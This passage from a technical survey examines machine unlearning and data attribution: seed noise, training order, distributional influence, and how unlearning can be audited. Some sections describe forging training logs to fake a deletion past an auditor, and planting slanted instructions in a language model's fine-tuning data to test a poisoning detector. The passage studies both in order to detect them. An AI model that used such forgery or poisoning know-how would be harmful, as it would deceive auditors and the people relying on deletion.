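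Researchers who would judge outputs without a retrained model also accept limits to their view. Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay say that approximating a retrained model is suitable when someone wants specific examples deleted, and they limit their proposal to data with shared characteristics, such as a category. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay accept that output guarantees may not satisfy privacy laws, which mostly concern how companies process data. They want separate research on stopping attackers from recovering training examples from the weights, and call this research and work on outputs "necessary and complementary".

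A hospital that must honour a patient's withdrawal from a study could reasonably need both guarantees. Closeness to a retrained model would show that the hospital had stopped using the patient's records, and a limit on outputs would show how rarely its system reveals the diagnosis to people asking ordinary questions.

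## Whether the comparison is well defined when training is random

When training is random, "the retrained model" refers to a distribution of models. A hospital that retrains its model without one patient's records will get a different model each time it changes the random seed. One of these models might misdiagnose a later patient whom another diagnoses correctly, although neither trained on the deleted records.

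The (ε, δ) definition of unlearning already compares distributions, so it can handle random training. Randomness is still a problem for measurement, because a difference between two individual models could come from the missing data or from the seed.

### How many runs a small effect needs

Suppose that removing an example raises the loss on a test question by 0.01 on average, and that the loss varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance across seeds is then 0.05², or 0.0025. Ilyas and Engstrom call this variance the "irreducible" part of a prediction's squared error, because no choice of attribution method affects it. A method that predicts the average effect perfectly therefore still has an average squared error of 0.0025 on new runs. A method that always predicts no effect adds only 0.01², for a total of 0.0026. A single retrained model would provide almost no evidence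 about which method is better.

More runs help, but slowly. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, while accepting a 5 percent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist, a researcher needs about

runs in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent and the 0.84 from the 80 percent. Here the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 25, or 392 runs with the training example and another 392 without it. An effect of 0.05 would need only 16 runs in each group, and an effect of 0.001 would need 39,200. Someone studying many training examples can reuse the runs on the full data but needs a new group of retrained models for each example.

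### What a shared seed can do

Pairing runs that share a seed can reduce these numbers. If a seed lowers the loss by the same amount in both runs, subtracting one loss from the other removes the seed's effect. When both groups have the same spread and the correlation within pairs is r, the researcher needs about 392 × (1 − r) pairs. That is about 39 pairs when r is 0.9, but pairing gives no reduction when r is 0.

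Removing data can weaken the correlation. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that training begins with a "chaotic" phase, in which even tiny disturbances reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge. This effect fades rapidly as training continues. Removing an example disturbs training in this way from the first update that would have used it. The runs with and without the example can then settle in different minima, even if the other examples arrive in the same order. Removing an example that first appears late in training should separate the runs much less.

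MAGIC makes accurate predictions with a fixed seed, but Ilyas and Engstrom restricted the method to training procedures that respond smoothly to small changes in the data.

Even without chaos, sharing a seed may help very little. When gradient descent fits the three-point line for only three updates and the runs with and without (3,6) share a starting slope, the effect of removing the point is −1.02 for one starting slope and −0.23 for the other. The standard deviation of these effects is 0.39, compared with 0.42 when the runs start independently. Pairing cancels little of the variation because the starting slope affects the result far more once the third point is removed.

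Two runs with the same seed and the same data may still differ on real hardware. In *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) fixed the usual random choices but left several GPU operations that could produce slightly different gradients each time. Researchers who rely on pairing should probably first train twice with nothing changed and measure how much the results differ.

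### Single examples in the noise

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often leave-one-out effects stand out from this noise. They used two very small datasets so that they could remove every training image in turn. One had 150 training images of three handwritten digits and 900 test images, and the other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. They trained with ten seeds and used the last five checkpoints of each model as additional samples. For each pair of training and test images, they calculated a p-value for the effect of removing the training image on the loss for the test image.

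When the starting weights varied, the average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10. When only the order of the data varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487, so the starting weights contributed more noise than the data order. Larger models were also noisier. With the starting weights fixed, the average for the digits rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.786 for a vision transformer with small trainable adapters. These figures are more useful for comparing settings than as literal probabilities, since a well-calibrated test would average about 0.5 if no image had any effect.

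A minority of image pairs did show stable effects, and Nguyen and colleagues advise using attribution only for those. They also found that one method, Grad-Cos, gave scores that were more stable than the true effects. Grad-Cos scores a training example by how closely its gradient points in the same direction as the test example's. Its average p-value on the digits was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the true effects. They call this overconfident, and a score that hardly changes from seed to seed may still be wrong every time.

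On the digits, none of the attribution methods' average estimates correlated with the average true effects. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the methods fail to capture the effects of retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead attribute such failures to noise, arguing that leave-one-out effects are "not broken, just noisy". They trained a small network to predict concrete strength and removed single training examples. With few seeds, their predictions of the effects of removal had almost no correlation with the results of retraining. When they averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 0.9, even though the original and retrained models used independent seeds.

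This pattern follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the true average effects of different examples vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, and seeds add noise of 0.05 to each retrained model. Perfect predictions of the average effects would have a correlation of only 0.20 with the results of retraining once for each example. Averaging over ten runs would raise it to 0.53, and over 100 runs to 0.89. So a low correlation based on a few retrained models is poor evidence against an attribution method. The results from Mlodozeniec and colleagues don't vindicate the methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested, however, because Mlodozeniec and colleagues made their concrete predictions by differentiating through the whole training run, which is more accurate but takes more computation.

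### When the average misses the effect

Averaging over seeds is the simplest remedy, and the usual form of the linear datamodeling score tests how well a method ranks subsets by their average effect. But removing an example can also change how much the outcomes vary. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define the distributional influence of an example as

difference between (the distribution of the measurement with the example) and (the distribution without it).

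The researcher chooses how to measure the difference between training with and without an example. It could be the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. If each run gives one number and both sets have the same number of runs, one can calculate the 2-Wasserstein distance by sorting both sets of results, matching them in order, and taking the root mean square of the gaps. If three runs give 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 with the example and 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 without it, the mean doesn't change but the 2-Wasserstein distance is 0.33.

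In a synthetic regression problem with one input, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing the example x₃₀ shifted the average prediction at a test point the most. Removing x₃₁ shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, and x₃₁ was the most influential example by Wasserstein distance. A developer who wanted reliable results from each training run would have good reason to keep x₃₁, but a ranking by average effect would not show this.

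They then removed random tenths of the concrete data and of a handwritten digit dataset, retraining with 50 seeds each time, and ranked the subsets by their influence on the mean and on the variance. The overlap between the tenth of subsets with the most influence on the mean and the tenth that most increased the variance was only 8 percent for concrete and 11 percent for digits, compared with 10 percent expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because there were only 20 subsets and 50 runs give a rough estimate of a variance. If the results are normally distributed, detecting a 10 percent rise in the standard deviation would take about 860 runs in each group.

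To avoid so much retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train a set of models on the full data and shift each by the change predicted for it when data is removed. They use the shifted models in place of a sample of retrained ones. Influence functions can predict these changes, and on the digits, removing the examples they identified did reduce the variance. But in the broader ranking test, only differentiating through training captured changes in variance well.

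### Influence functions without a single minimum

The classical derivation of influence functions assumes that training always reaches the same minimum, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive them by following an ordinary training run for long enough.

Let the sensitivity be the rate at which the model's weights change as one example gets less weight in the loss. Each update changes it in two ways:

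new sensitivity = (1 − step size × curvature) × old sensitivity + step size × gradient.

The gradient is of the example's own loss, and in small-batch training it contributes only when the example is in the batch. The sensitivity stops changing when the curvature times the sensitivity equals the gradient. On the three-point line, the curvature is 14 and the gradient for (3,6) approaches −45/14, so the sensitivity settles at about −0.23. This equals the change in slope that the classical influence function predicts for removing the point.

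In a neural network, the curvature is the matrix H and the gradient is the vector g, so the sensitivity settles at H⁻¹g for whichever minimum the run has reached. A run with another seed may reach a different minimum and get a different estimate. The argument still holds, because it only requires each run to settle at some minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues can therefore use influence functions to shift a whole set of trained models.

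The theorem requires that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the weights stay bounded, and the run approach a minimum quickly enough. Many networks also have flat directions, in which the weights can move without changing the loss. H then has no ordinary inverse, so the formula uses a substitute that ignores those directions. The removed example's gradient must have no component along them, or the sensitivity would grow without limit. In an experiment on the concrete data, the correlation between influence functions and differentiation through training reached about 0.9 late in the run.

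The theorem explains why influence functions can work when the loss has many minima, but it concerns infinitesimal changes in an example's weight. Removing the example is a larger change and could make the run end at a different minimum. That wouldn't matter if such jumps left the overall distribution about where the shifts predict, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

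*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which even the full distribution of outcomes doesn't settle which data matter more. Removing one suspect example raises accuracy by 0.1 percent in every run, while removing another raises it by 1 percent but only in a tenth of runs, so the average gain is the same. A developer who retrains once will probably see a gain only after removing the first example, but one who trains many models and keeps the best should remove the second.

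Influence can be defined by how well someone could tell, from a measurement on the trained model, whether particular data had been left out of training. That person could wrongly conclude either that the data were missing or that they were present. A curve shows the lowest possible rate of one error for each rate of the other. Membership inference and differential privacy use the same mathematics, which is applied here to one actual dataset instead of the worst possible one.

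If both distributions are normal with the same spread, the distance between their means in standard deviations determines the whole curve. Panda and colleagues call this distance μ. An effect of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a μ of 0.2. Someone who saw one run and started with even odds could guess correctly which distribution it came from about 54 percent of the time.

Panda and colleagues prove that the curve approaches this normal form when training consists of many similar updates, so a single signed number can rank all the examples. However, the proof combines the information from every update and gives only an upper limit on the influence. The finished model's accuracy could still change a lot in a few runs and not at all in the rest, as it does for the occasional example.

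Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of retrained models. The f-INE algorithm instead estimates μ from a single training run on the full data, so it never trains a model without the suspect example. At regular points in the run, it compares the gradient of the test question with the gradients of two batches, one that includes the suspect example and one that doesn't. It then subtracts the similarities computed with an auxiliary model, to make the samples less dependent on one another, and treats the two resulting sets as samples from the two distributions.

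To test f-INE, Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with negatively slanted answers about Joe Biden to the data used to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B. More than 60 percent of these instructions were in the top fifth of f-INE's ranking, compared with 44 percent for LESS, which averages gradient similarities. One instruction, which asked for a story about Biden's childhood, had an only subtly slanted answer. It scored 2.64 on f-INE and 0.04 on LESS because the two sets of similarities had nearly the same average but one had a long tail.

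f-INE's scores also varied less across three training runs than those of LESS, with an average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean) 64 percent lower. Given what Nguyen and colleagues found about Grad-Cos, this stability is weaker evidence for f-INE than its success at finding planted data. That success suggests f-INE is useful for cleaning datasets, but it doesn't show that the scores predict what would happen after retraining.

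### Seeds in comparisons of unlearning methods

Researchers commonly compare unlearning methods by training one original model and running each method on it several times. Lanyon and colleagues tested this practice on the 20-class and 100-class versions of the CIFAR image dataset. For each version, they trained 75 original models using ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and ran each unlearning method ten times on every model. The table gives results for removing an entire class, with accuracy measured on new images of that class. The standard deviations are square roots of the average variances that Lanyon and colleagues report.

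| Method | Spread across original models (points) | Spread across unlearning runs (points) | Original models needed for a 95% interval of ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Synaptic Dampening, corrected code | 21.3 | 0 | 1,749 |
| UNSIR | 6.2 | 4.8 | 184 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.5 | 1.3 | 12 |
| Random Labels | 0 | 0 | 1 |

UNSIR damages the model's performance on the class and then repairs its performance on the other classes. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate an incompetent model on the forget set, and Random Labels trains it on wrong labels for that set. The averages hide large differences between classes, so the last column is only a rough guide.

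Repeating the unlearning step can't make up for having only one original model. With I original models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

(variance across original models + variance across unlearning runs ÷ J) ÷ I.

For UNSIR, an estimate from ten unlearning runs on one original model has a standard deviation of 6.4 points, compared with 2.5 for one run on each of ten original models. Selective Synaptic Dampening is a more extreme case because the corrected code always gives the same result for the same original model. A researcher who ran it ten times on one original model would see no variation and might think the result was precise.

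Its spread of 21.3 points should be read with some caution. The original code averaged gradients within batches before squaring them, which made the method depend on how the images were shuffled. Lanyon and colleagues fixed this but didn't retune the method's settings. With the original code, the spread across original models was only about 0.3 points on the forgotten class, but on the other classes it was larger than with the corrected code.

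Lanyon and colleagues measured these spreads but did not count how often the ranking of methods changes. In *SUPREME*, a later study by the same group, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) removed a random 0.1 percent of 17,534 celebrity photographs and compared each unlearned model's accuracy on the removed pictures with that of a retrained model, using ten seeds. On a vision transformer, Selective Synaptic Dampening fell short of the retrained model by an average of 55 points (standard deviation 38) and Random Labels by 77 points (standard deviation 12). If the shortfalls were independent and roughly normal, a comparison using one seed would reverse their order about three times in ten. Even the averages over ten seeds don't clearly separate the two methods.

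Some of that variation comes from the forget set, which had only about 18 pictures and was different for each seed. A single picture therefore changed the accuracy by more than 5 points. When Andreou and colleagues instead removed all pictures of one person, Selective Synaptic Dampening matched the retrained transformer's accuracy on that person exactly for all ten seeds. This match is less surprising, since a model never trained on a person's name as a label would not have learned to output it.

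In the experiments by Lanyon and colleagues, the retrained models generally varied less than the unlearned ones. A researcher with limited computing time should therefore probably use more of it to train additional original models than additional retrained ones. Repeated training is practical for at least some language models, since fine-tuning a one-billion-weight Llama model on the invented authors in *TOFU* took Lanyon and colleagues about ten minutes.

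### Which questions have an answer

A single retrained model is enough for a hospital that only has to honour a deletion request. Any model trained from scratch on the remaining records is a draw from the right distribution, so the hospital doesn't need to know how other draws would have turned out. One run is also enough to determine what a particular model would have output if the same training run had given a document zero weight, provided the hardware repeats its calculations exactly.

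Other questions can be answered only for a distribution of training runs. Someone deciding whether to drop a data source from the next run needs to know what usually happens without it, and perhaps how often something goes badly wrong. Whether an unlearning method matches retraining is also a question about distributions. A comparison of one unlearned model with one retrained model may be accurate for those two models but give a poor idea of the method.

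Some effects are real but too small to measure by retraining. If removing one web page changed a benchmark loss by 0.0001 on average, with the same standard deviation of 0.05, detecting the change would take nearly four million runs in each group. But the size of an effect depends on what researchers measure. A handful of runs would show how much the mislabelled cat picture affects the model's answer for that picture. Researchers can also remove a thousand similar pages together and look for a larger effect, but this doesn't reveal what any single page contributed.

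## Whether the order of training changes the answer

Two developers can train on the same examples and get different models because they used the examples in a different order. Some of this variation comes from the random seed, but developers also choose an order deliberately, for example by training a language model on general text, then instructions, then examples of safe behaviour. Definitions of retrain equivalence usually specify only which examples remain, not the order in which the retrained model should learn them.

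*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that dependence on training order makes the retrained model an "ill-posed" target for local unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set. Most practical methods for large language models are local or nearly so, because going back through the retain set takes too much computation.

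### Opposite orders on the three-point line

Their theorem concerns two-stage ridge regression. Each stage fits its own data by least squares, with a penalty on the squared distance from the previous stage's weights. The second stage therefore partly preserves what the first one learned.

Two models each start from a slope of 0 and train in two stages, one on (1,1) and (2,2) and the other on (3,6), with a weight of 1 on the penalty. The model that sees (3,6) last has a slope of 0.83 after the first stage and 1.88 after the second, while the model that sees it first ends with a slope of 1.13. If someone asks for (3,6) to be forgotten, only one stage remains, so retraining gives a slope of 0.83 for both models.

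A slope of 2 fits (3,6) exactly. Each step of gradient ascent with a step size of 0.01 multiplies the slope's distance from 2 by 1.18.

| Gradient ascent steps | Slope if (3,6) came last | Slope if (3,6) came first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.88 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 0.79 |
| 14 | 0.82 | −6.79 |

Each model passes close to the target, but after a different number of steps. The gap between them grows from 0.75 to 7.6.

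Yu and colleagues prove that this happens for models with many weights. After enough steps t,

average squared difference in predictions ≥ (σ² × g² ÷ 4m) × (1 + ρ)²ᵗ.

Here m is the number of test inputs, and g is the size of the initial difference in weights, counting only directions that affect predictions on the forget set. The constant σ is the least that a unit difference in those directions can change the test predictions as a whole. The growth rate ρ depends on the step size and the forget set's inputs. On the line, g is 0.75 and ρ is 0.18. The forget set's labels cancel because they contribute equally to both models' updates. If the data come from continuous distributions, then with probability 1, g is nonzero and the models diverge.

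Gradient ascent widens the difference between the two models, whatever caused it. Two models that differed because of their seeds would diverge in the same way. So the theorem is partly about the instability of gradient ascent, and training order is one source of the differences that gradient ascent magnifies.

### The language-model experiments

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on four datasets: general instructions, the invented authors from *TOFU*, grade-school mathematics problems, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set and came first, second, third or last, while the other three datasets kept the same relative order.

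Each model then went through one pass of unlearning with each of three local methods. Besides gradient ascent, these were NPO, which pushes less hard as a response becomes less likely than it was in the original model, and SimNPO, which drops the comparison with the original model. The forget score is the fall in the average log-probability of the refusal and 20 paraphrases of it. These are the scores for gradient ascent:

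| Model | Refusals learned first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

If the logarithms are natural, a score of 7.89 means refusals became about 2,700 times less likely, and a score of 0.18 means they became only 16 percent less likely. The negative score means refusals became more likely. The two largest models used a smaller step size, so their scores aren't comparable with the others.

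Forgetting was slowest when the refusals came last in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect. Both exceptions were Qwen models with SimNPO, although the paper mentions only one. In the line example, a model that has just learned (3,6) fits that point closely, so the gradient is small and the first steps barely move the slope. This may be one reason for the effect, but it can't fully explain it in language models, because some Llama models gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning and still diverged.

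The side effects also depended on the order. Under gradient ascent, the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math problems, differed between orderings by up to 24 percentage points for Llama 13B and 28 points for Qwen 14B. Most of these results come from a single run. When Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four seeds on Qwen 1.5B, the results were consistent for the first few steps but became steadily less so.

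A smaller experiment used a three-billion-parameter Llama model and 40 prompts. For each prompt, the model was taught two differently worded harmful answers and a refusal. This was repeated in all six possible orders, and one of the harmful wordings was then unlearned from each of the six resulting models. In the two models that had learned that wording first, the other harmful wording also became unlikely, which is usually what a developer wants. In the other four, only the unlearned wording became unlikely.

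### One target or several?

Yu and colleagues did not compare any of these models with a retrained one, so the results don't show how close any of them came to it. The argument relies on the differences between the unlearned models. Two models within a given distance of the same reference can be at most twice that distance apart, so if they are further apart, at least one of them is more than the given distance from the reference.

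This requires a single reference. Suppose the request is to delete (2,2) instead of (3,6). Retraining without (2,2) in each model's own order gives a slope of 1.85 if (3,6) comes last and 1.40 if it comes first. Two unlearned models could then have slopes 0.45 apart and each match its own reference exactly. Sarmasarkar and colleagues allow a separate reference for every combination of starting weights and data order in their audit of unlearning algorithms.

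Using a separate reference for each training order would answer much of the general claim that order makes retrain equivalence ill-posed, but it wouldn't fix gradient ascent. The gap between the two unlearned models grows without limit while the gap between their targets stays fixed, so the same long run can't bring both models to their targets. In the line-fitting example, gradient ascent on (2,2) even raises the slope of 1.88, moving it away from its target of 1.85.

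Separate references do not explain the results of the main experiments either. The refusals made up an entire stage, the other stages always came in the same order, and Yu and colleagues restarted the optimiser and its schedule at each stage. Leaving out the refusals therefore gives the same retraining procedure for all four models. In the six-order experiment, leaving out the unlearned wording gives two procedures, each shared by three models. In each group of three, one model also forgot the alternative wording and two did not.

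The larger limitation is that the results cover only a few methods. The proof covers gradient ascent in a linear model, and the experiments add two other local methods. Yu and colleagues leave out methods that use the retain set, that prepare for unlearning during training, or that come with certificates based on stronger assumptions. They conclude that an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: using only the forget set, working without knowledge of the training history, and achieving retrain equivalence.

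A developer who knows the training order can sometimes do much better. In the line example, one gradient ascent step of size 0.5 changes the slope from 1.88 to exactly 0.83, because it reverses the last training stage. The same step takes the other model from 1.13 to −6.67. Developers who trained a model should know the order they used, so the result matters most for people who modify a model that someone else trained.

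Attribution has a similar choice of reference. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* removes an example only from the update that used it and keeps the rest of the run in order. Under this definition, two copies of a document can have different effects, whereas influence functions give them the same score because they are calculated only from the finished model. In a language model with 410 million weights, estimated influence was high very briefly at the start of training, stayed low for a long period, then rose gradually towards the end. Selecting data carefully only in the early and late periods, which made up less than half of training, improved the model about as much as doing so throughout.

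### Fabricating a training record

Separate training runs on the same data can produce different weights. Different datasets can also produce the same weights, and *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how a developer could use this to fake a deletion without changing the model.

An auditor might ask for a training log that lists the weights before each update and the batch used, then repeat each update to check that it produces the next recorded weights. To fake a deletion, the developer looks for a batch that leaves out the deleted example but produces nearly the same update, and logs that batch instead. For instance, when the slope is 0, the examples (3,6) and (2,9) produce identical updates because the product xy is 18 for both. At other slopes the two updates differ, so the developer may need a new substitute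 each time the deleted example appears.

Large batches make it easier to substitute one batch for another. An update averages the gradients of the examples in a batch, and the variance of that average is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so two large random batches from the same source give similar updates. Thudi and colleagues prove that, for any error tolerance above zero, the probability that one dataset can stand in for another from the same source approaches 1 as the batches grow. They also tested substitution on a small classifier of handwritten digits, drawing random batches that left out the deleted image and keeping the one whose update was closest to the original. With 1,000 images per batch, the resulting weights were about 0.000001 from those in the log.

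Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much honest recomputations of a training update differ, to test whether a forged update could pass as honest. Repeating an update on the same hardware with deterministic settings gave no difference, while changing the type of GPU gave differences of up to about 0.000001 for the digit classifier. When a forger had to replace every example in a batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than honest ones at ordinary precision, so an auditor would notice.

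Replacing one example in a batch of 100 was harder to detect. This is the relevant case for a person who wants a single record deleted. With bfloat16, a low-precision number format, the forged updates sometimes differed no more than honest ones. However, the forger has to replace the record every time it appears, and the errors varied greatly during training. They were larger when the model's loss on the record was still high, as it often is early on.

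Setting the auditor's tolerance is also difficult. An auditor who allows only the tiny errors seen on one type of GPU could reject an honest log from another type. Suliman and colleagues describe a stricter proposal that allows no error, which works only if the auditor has the original hardware and software.

A forger could invent examples instead of using real ones. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove for several kinds of model that the examples able to imitate a given gradient make up a very small share of all possible examples. In the line-fitting example, the points that imitate (3,6) from a slope of 0 lie on the curve xy = 18, and near matches lie in a narrow band around it. Dixit, Hui and Saab argue that a forger would need unusual data, which statistical tests could detect. Together with the larger errors that real examples tend to leave, this makes undetectable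 forgery look much harder than the original theorem suggests, though it doesn't rule out a better forgery method.

### What an audit would have to check

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only for the procedure that produced a model. No one can tell from the weights alone whether the developer used a record, and a training log isn't proof either if someone could have fabricated the list of batches.

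This objection is strong against papers that treat a small distance between weights as proof of deletion, but weaker against the (ε, δ) definition, which already compares procedures. It concerns the evidence for deletion, since a hospital that honestly retrains without a patient's records has deleted them even if it can't prove this to anyone.

Thudi and colleagues also say that forgery makes attribution ill-defined, since a different batch could have produced the same update. That seems too strong, because if a developer knows which batch the run actually used, the effect of removing an example from it is still well defined.

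An audit has to establish that the unlearning procedure removes the influence of data and that the developer ran it. Audits like the one by Sarmasarkar and colleagues test whether the procedure works, but they don't show whether a company ran it on its own model.

Cryptography could help verify how a model was trained. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer first commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later ask questions about the data and receive answers with proofs, without seeing the data. According to the survey, proving that training was done correctly is substantially harder than proving that a model's answers were computed correctly, and researchers have only begun to build prototypes. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies such proofs to unlearning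 and explicitly treats forged batches as a threat.

A developer could correctly compute an update on a forged batch, so Thudi and colleagues think audits would need controls on where the data came from as well as proof of correct computation. They suggest that a regulator could bear the cost of verifying a training run, which few users could afford. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) reviewed the standard benchmarks and found none that measures whether a provider can check the deletion of an individual record after training.

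### When the model shapes its later data

In the cases discussed so far, removing an example leaves the other examples unchanged. In reinforcement learning, where a model tries actions and learns from rewards, removing an example can change the examples that come after it.

A program chooses between two slot machines, starting with estimated payouts of 5 for machine A and 4 for machine B. It always plays the machine with the higher estimate, then replaces that estimate with the average of the old estimate and the payout. It plays A first and gets 0, so A's estimate falls to 2.5. It then plays B and gets 10, which raises B's estimate to 7, and from then on it prefers B.

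If we remove what the program learned from the first play but keep the record of the second, the estimates are 5 and 7, and the program still prefers B. This calculation misses the effect of the bad luck. A program that hadn't learned from it would have played A again. If A then gave 5, the estimate for A would have stayed at 5, and the program would never have tried B.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* calls these two comparisons replay and intervention. The paper proves that in a learning problem with just two rounds, they can even have opposite signs, so that an experience looks harmful under replay when it was actually helpful. For a small change in how much the model learns from an experience,

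effect under intervention = average effect under replay + effect of the change in later data.

Replay leaves out the last term. The paper also proves that more replay can't generally recover it, even if someone knows how likely every possible later record was and how the altered model would have learned from each one. That information doesn't include how the environment would have responded to a different model.

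Existing records are enough to calculate the missing term if the model influences later data only through its choice of actions and the probability of each choice is known. Each record is then weighted by how much more or less likely the altered model would have been to take the same actions. The original model must have had some chance of taking every action the altered model might take. The slot-machine program fails this condition because it always plays the machine with the higher estimate, so its records contain nothing about playing A a second time.

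Reinforcement learning on a fixed list of mathematics problems with an automatic grader seems to fit the condition fairly well, since the model's answers don't change the later problems or the grading rule. A chatbot that learns from its users doesn't fit it, because its answers affect what people ask next. But the paper shows that for a simple learner that keeps trying both options, the gap between replay and intervention shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so replay may be accurate enough when each update is small.

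For a chatbot, "retrained without this conversation" could mean training on all the other recorded conversations, or redeploying an altered chatbot to its users and collecting new conversations. Only the first is practical, and it satisfies the usual definition of example deletion. But some of the recorded conversations might never have taken place without the deleted one, so the deleted conversation can still affect the retrained model indirectly.

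## Which kind of similarity to the retrained model counts

After fixing the data, the seeds and the training order, a researcher must still decide what an unlearned model must have in common with the retrained one. The two could give similar answers, have similar internal activity, or learn the deleted material at a similar speed if later trained on it. The (ε, δ) definition covers all of these because it applies to every set of models, including the set of models that learn a deleted fact within ten updates. But Yoon and colleagues also accept definitions that compare only the models' outputs on a range of prompts chosen by the researcher.

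Comparing outputs can miss differences in how two models respond to further training. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay used a two-weight model with output a × b × x. Suppose the retrained model has a = 1 and b = 1, while the unlearned model has a = 10 and b = 0.1. Both output x for every x, so no prompt can distinguish them. Now train each for one step on the example (1,2), moving each weight by 0.01 times the error times the other weight. The retrained model's output for x = 1 rises from 1 to 1.01 × 1.01, or about 1.02. The unlearned model's output rises from 1 to 10.001 × 0.2, or about 2.00, so it learns the example in one step.

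### Comparing answers

After finding that forget quality depended heavily on the wording of the reference answer, Cho and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no reference answer. They sample 100 answers to each question from each model and calculate how probable every answer is under both:

FADE compares the probabilities that the retrained and unlearned models assign to the same answers. It is the sum of two averages. The first is the average of log(P retrained ÷ P unlearned) over the retrained model's answers, and the second is the average of log(P unlearned ÷ P retrained) over the unlearned model's answers, where P is the probability each model assigns to an answer.

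A FADE of zero means the two models are equally likely to give any particular answer. Since retrained models differ from one another, Cho and colleagues use the FADE between models retrained with different seeds as the best score a method could realistically reach.

None of the five methods they tried on *TOFU* came close to that score, and two moved further from it as unlearning went on. One question is about what an invented author's father did for a living. Three retrained models gave the answer "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities of 15, 41 and 18 percent. The closest unlearned model gave it a probability of about one in a billion, and another repeated the word "narratives". For image generators made to unlearn a painter's style, FADE rose from between 84 and 108 before unlearning to between 149 and 342 afterwards, compared with less than 2 between retrained models.

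A model can have a high FADE without retaining the deleted knowledge. One that writes nonsense, for example, has a high FADE because it assigns almost no probability to the retrained model's sensible guesses. A low FADE indicates similarity to the retrained model only on the questions the researcher asked.

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) shows that the choice of questions matters even when a retrained model is available. Yang and Yeung trained nine small language models on invented facts, trained matching models without the facts to be forgotten, and scored 820 unlearned models. Many unlearned models were close to the retrained one on the wordings used in training but still favoured the forgotten facts in new wordings. On average, their loss on the new wordings was 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never learned, which corresponds to about 17 times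 the probability.

More paraphrases would catch many of these models, but not all. Yang and Yeung also built a model that keeps all its knowledge and lowers the scores of the forgotten answers by a fixed amount. It passed every output test in 12 of 45 cases. They note that a brief relearning test would expose it.

### Comparing internal activity

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, studied image classifiers that had unlearned one class of pictures. They trained ten models without that class and compared activity in the layer just before the output. Their main measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), calculates how similar a model's activity is for each pair of pictures, then compares the pattern of similarities between two models. A score of 1 means that the patterns match.

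On pictures of the forgotten class, pairs of retrained models typically had a CKA between 0.78 and 0.84, while the original model scored 0.58 against the retrained ones. Selective Synaptic Dampening raised this only to 0.60, although its model got every forgotten picture wrong and 97 percent of the others right, which looks like excellent unlearning. SCRUB scored 0.52 and Amnesiac 0.09. All seven methods fell outside the range for retrained models.

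This mismatch is harder to interpret. Yong and colleagues prove that two models can give identical outputs with different internal activity, but the difference need not contain any information about the deleted pictures. Similar activity also doesn't guarantee that two models will learn in the same way. CKA ignores the overall scale of the activity, so the two-weight models would score a perfect 1 even though one learns the new example far faster.

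### Testing whether information has left the weights

Researchers had long measured how many updates an unlearned model needs to recover what it lost. Deeb and Roger (2024) objected in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that this number had no reliable baseline. Training a model on a fact also teaches it that fact, so recovery alone can't show that the fact was still in the weights.

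They defined removal by asking whether the weights would have been predictably different if the fact had been different. Suppose a model learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If Y is the true year, θ the original weights and U(θ) the unlearned weights, removal requires

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A model retrained without the fact meets this condition if nothing else in its data reveals the year. A model with random weights would meet it too, so the condition is much weaker than retrain equivalence.

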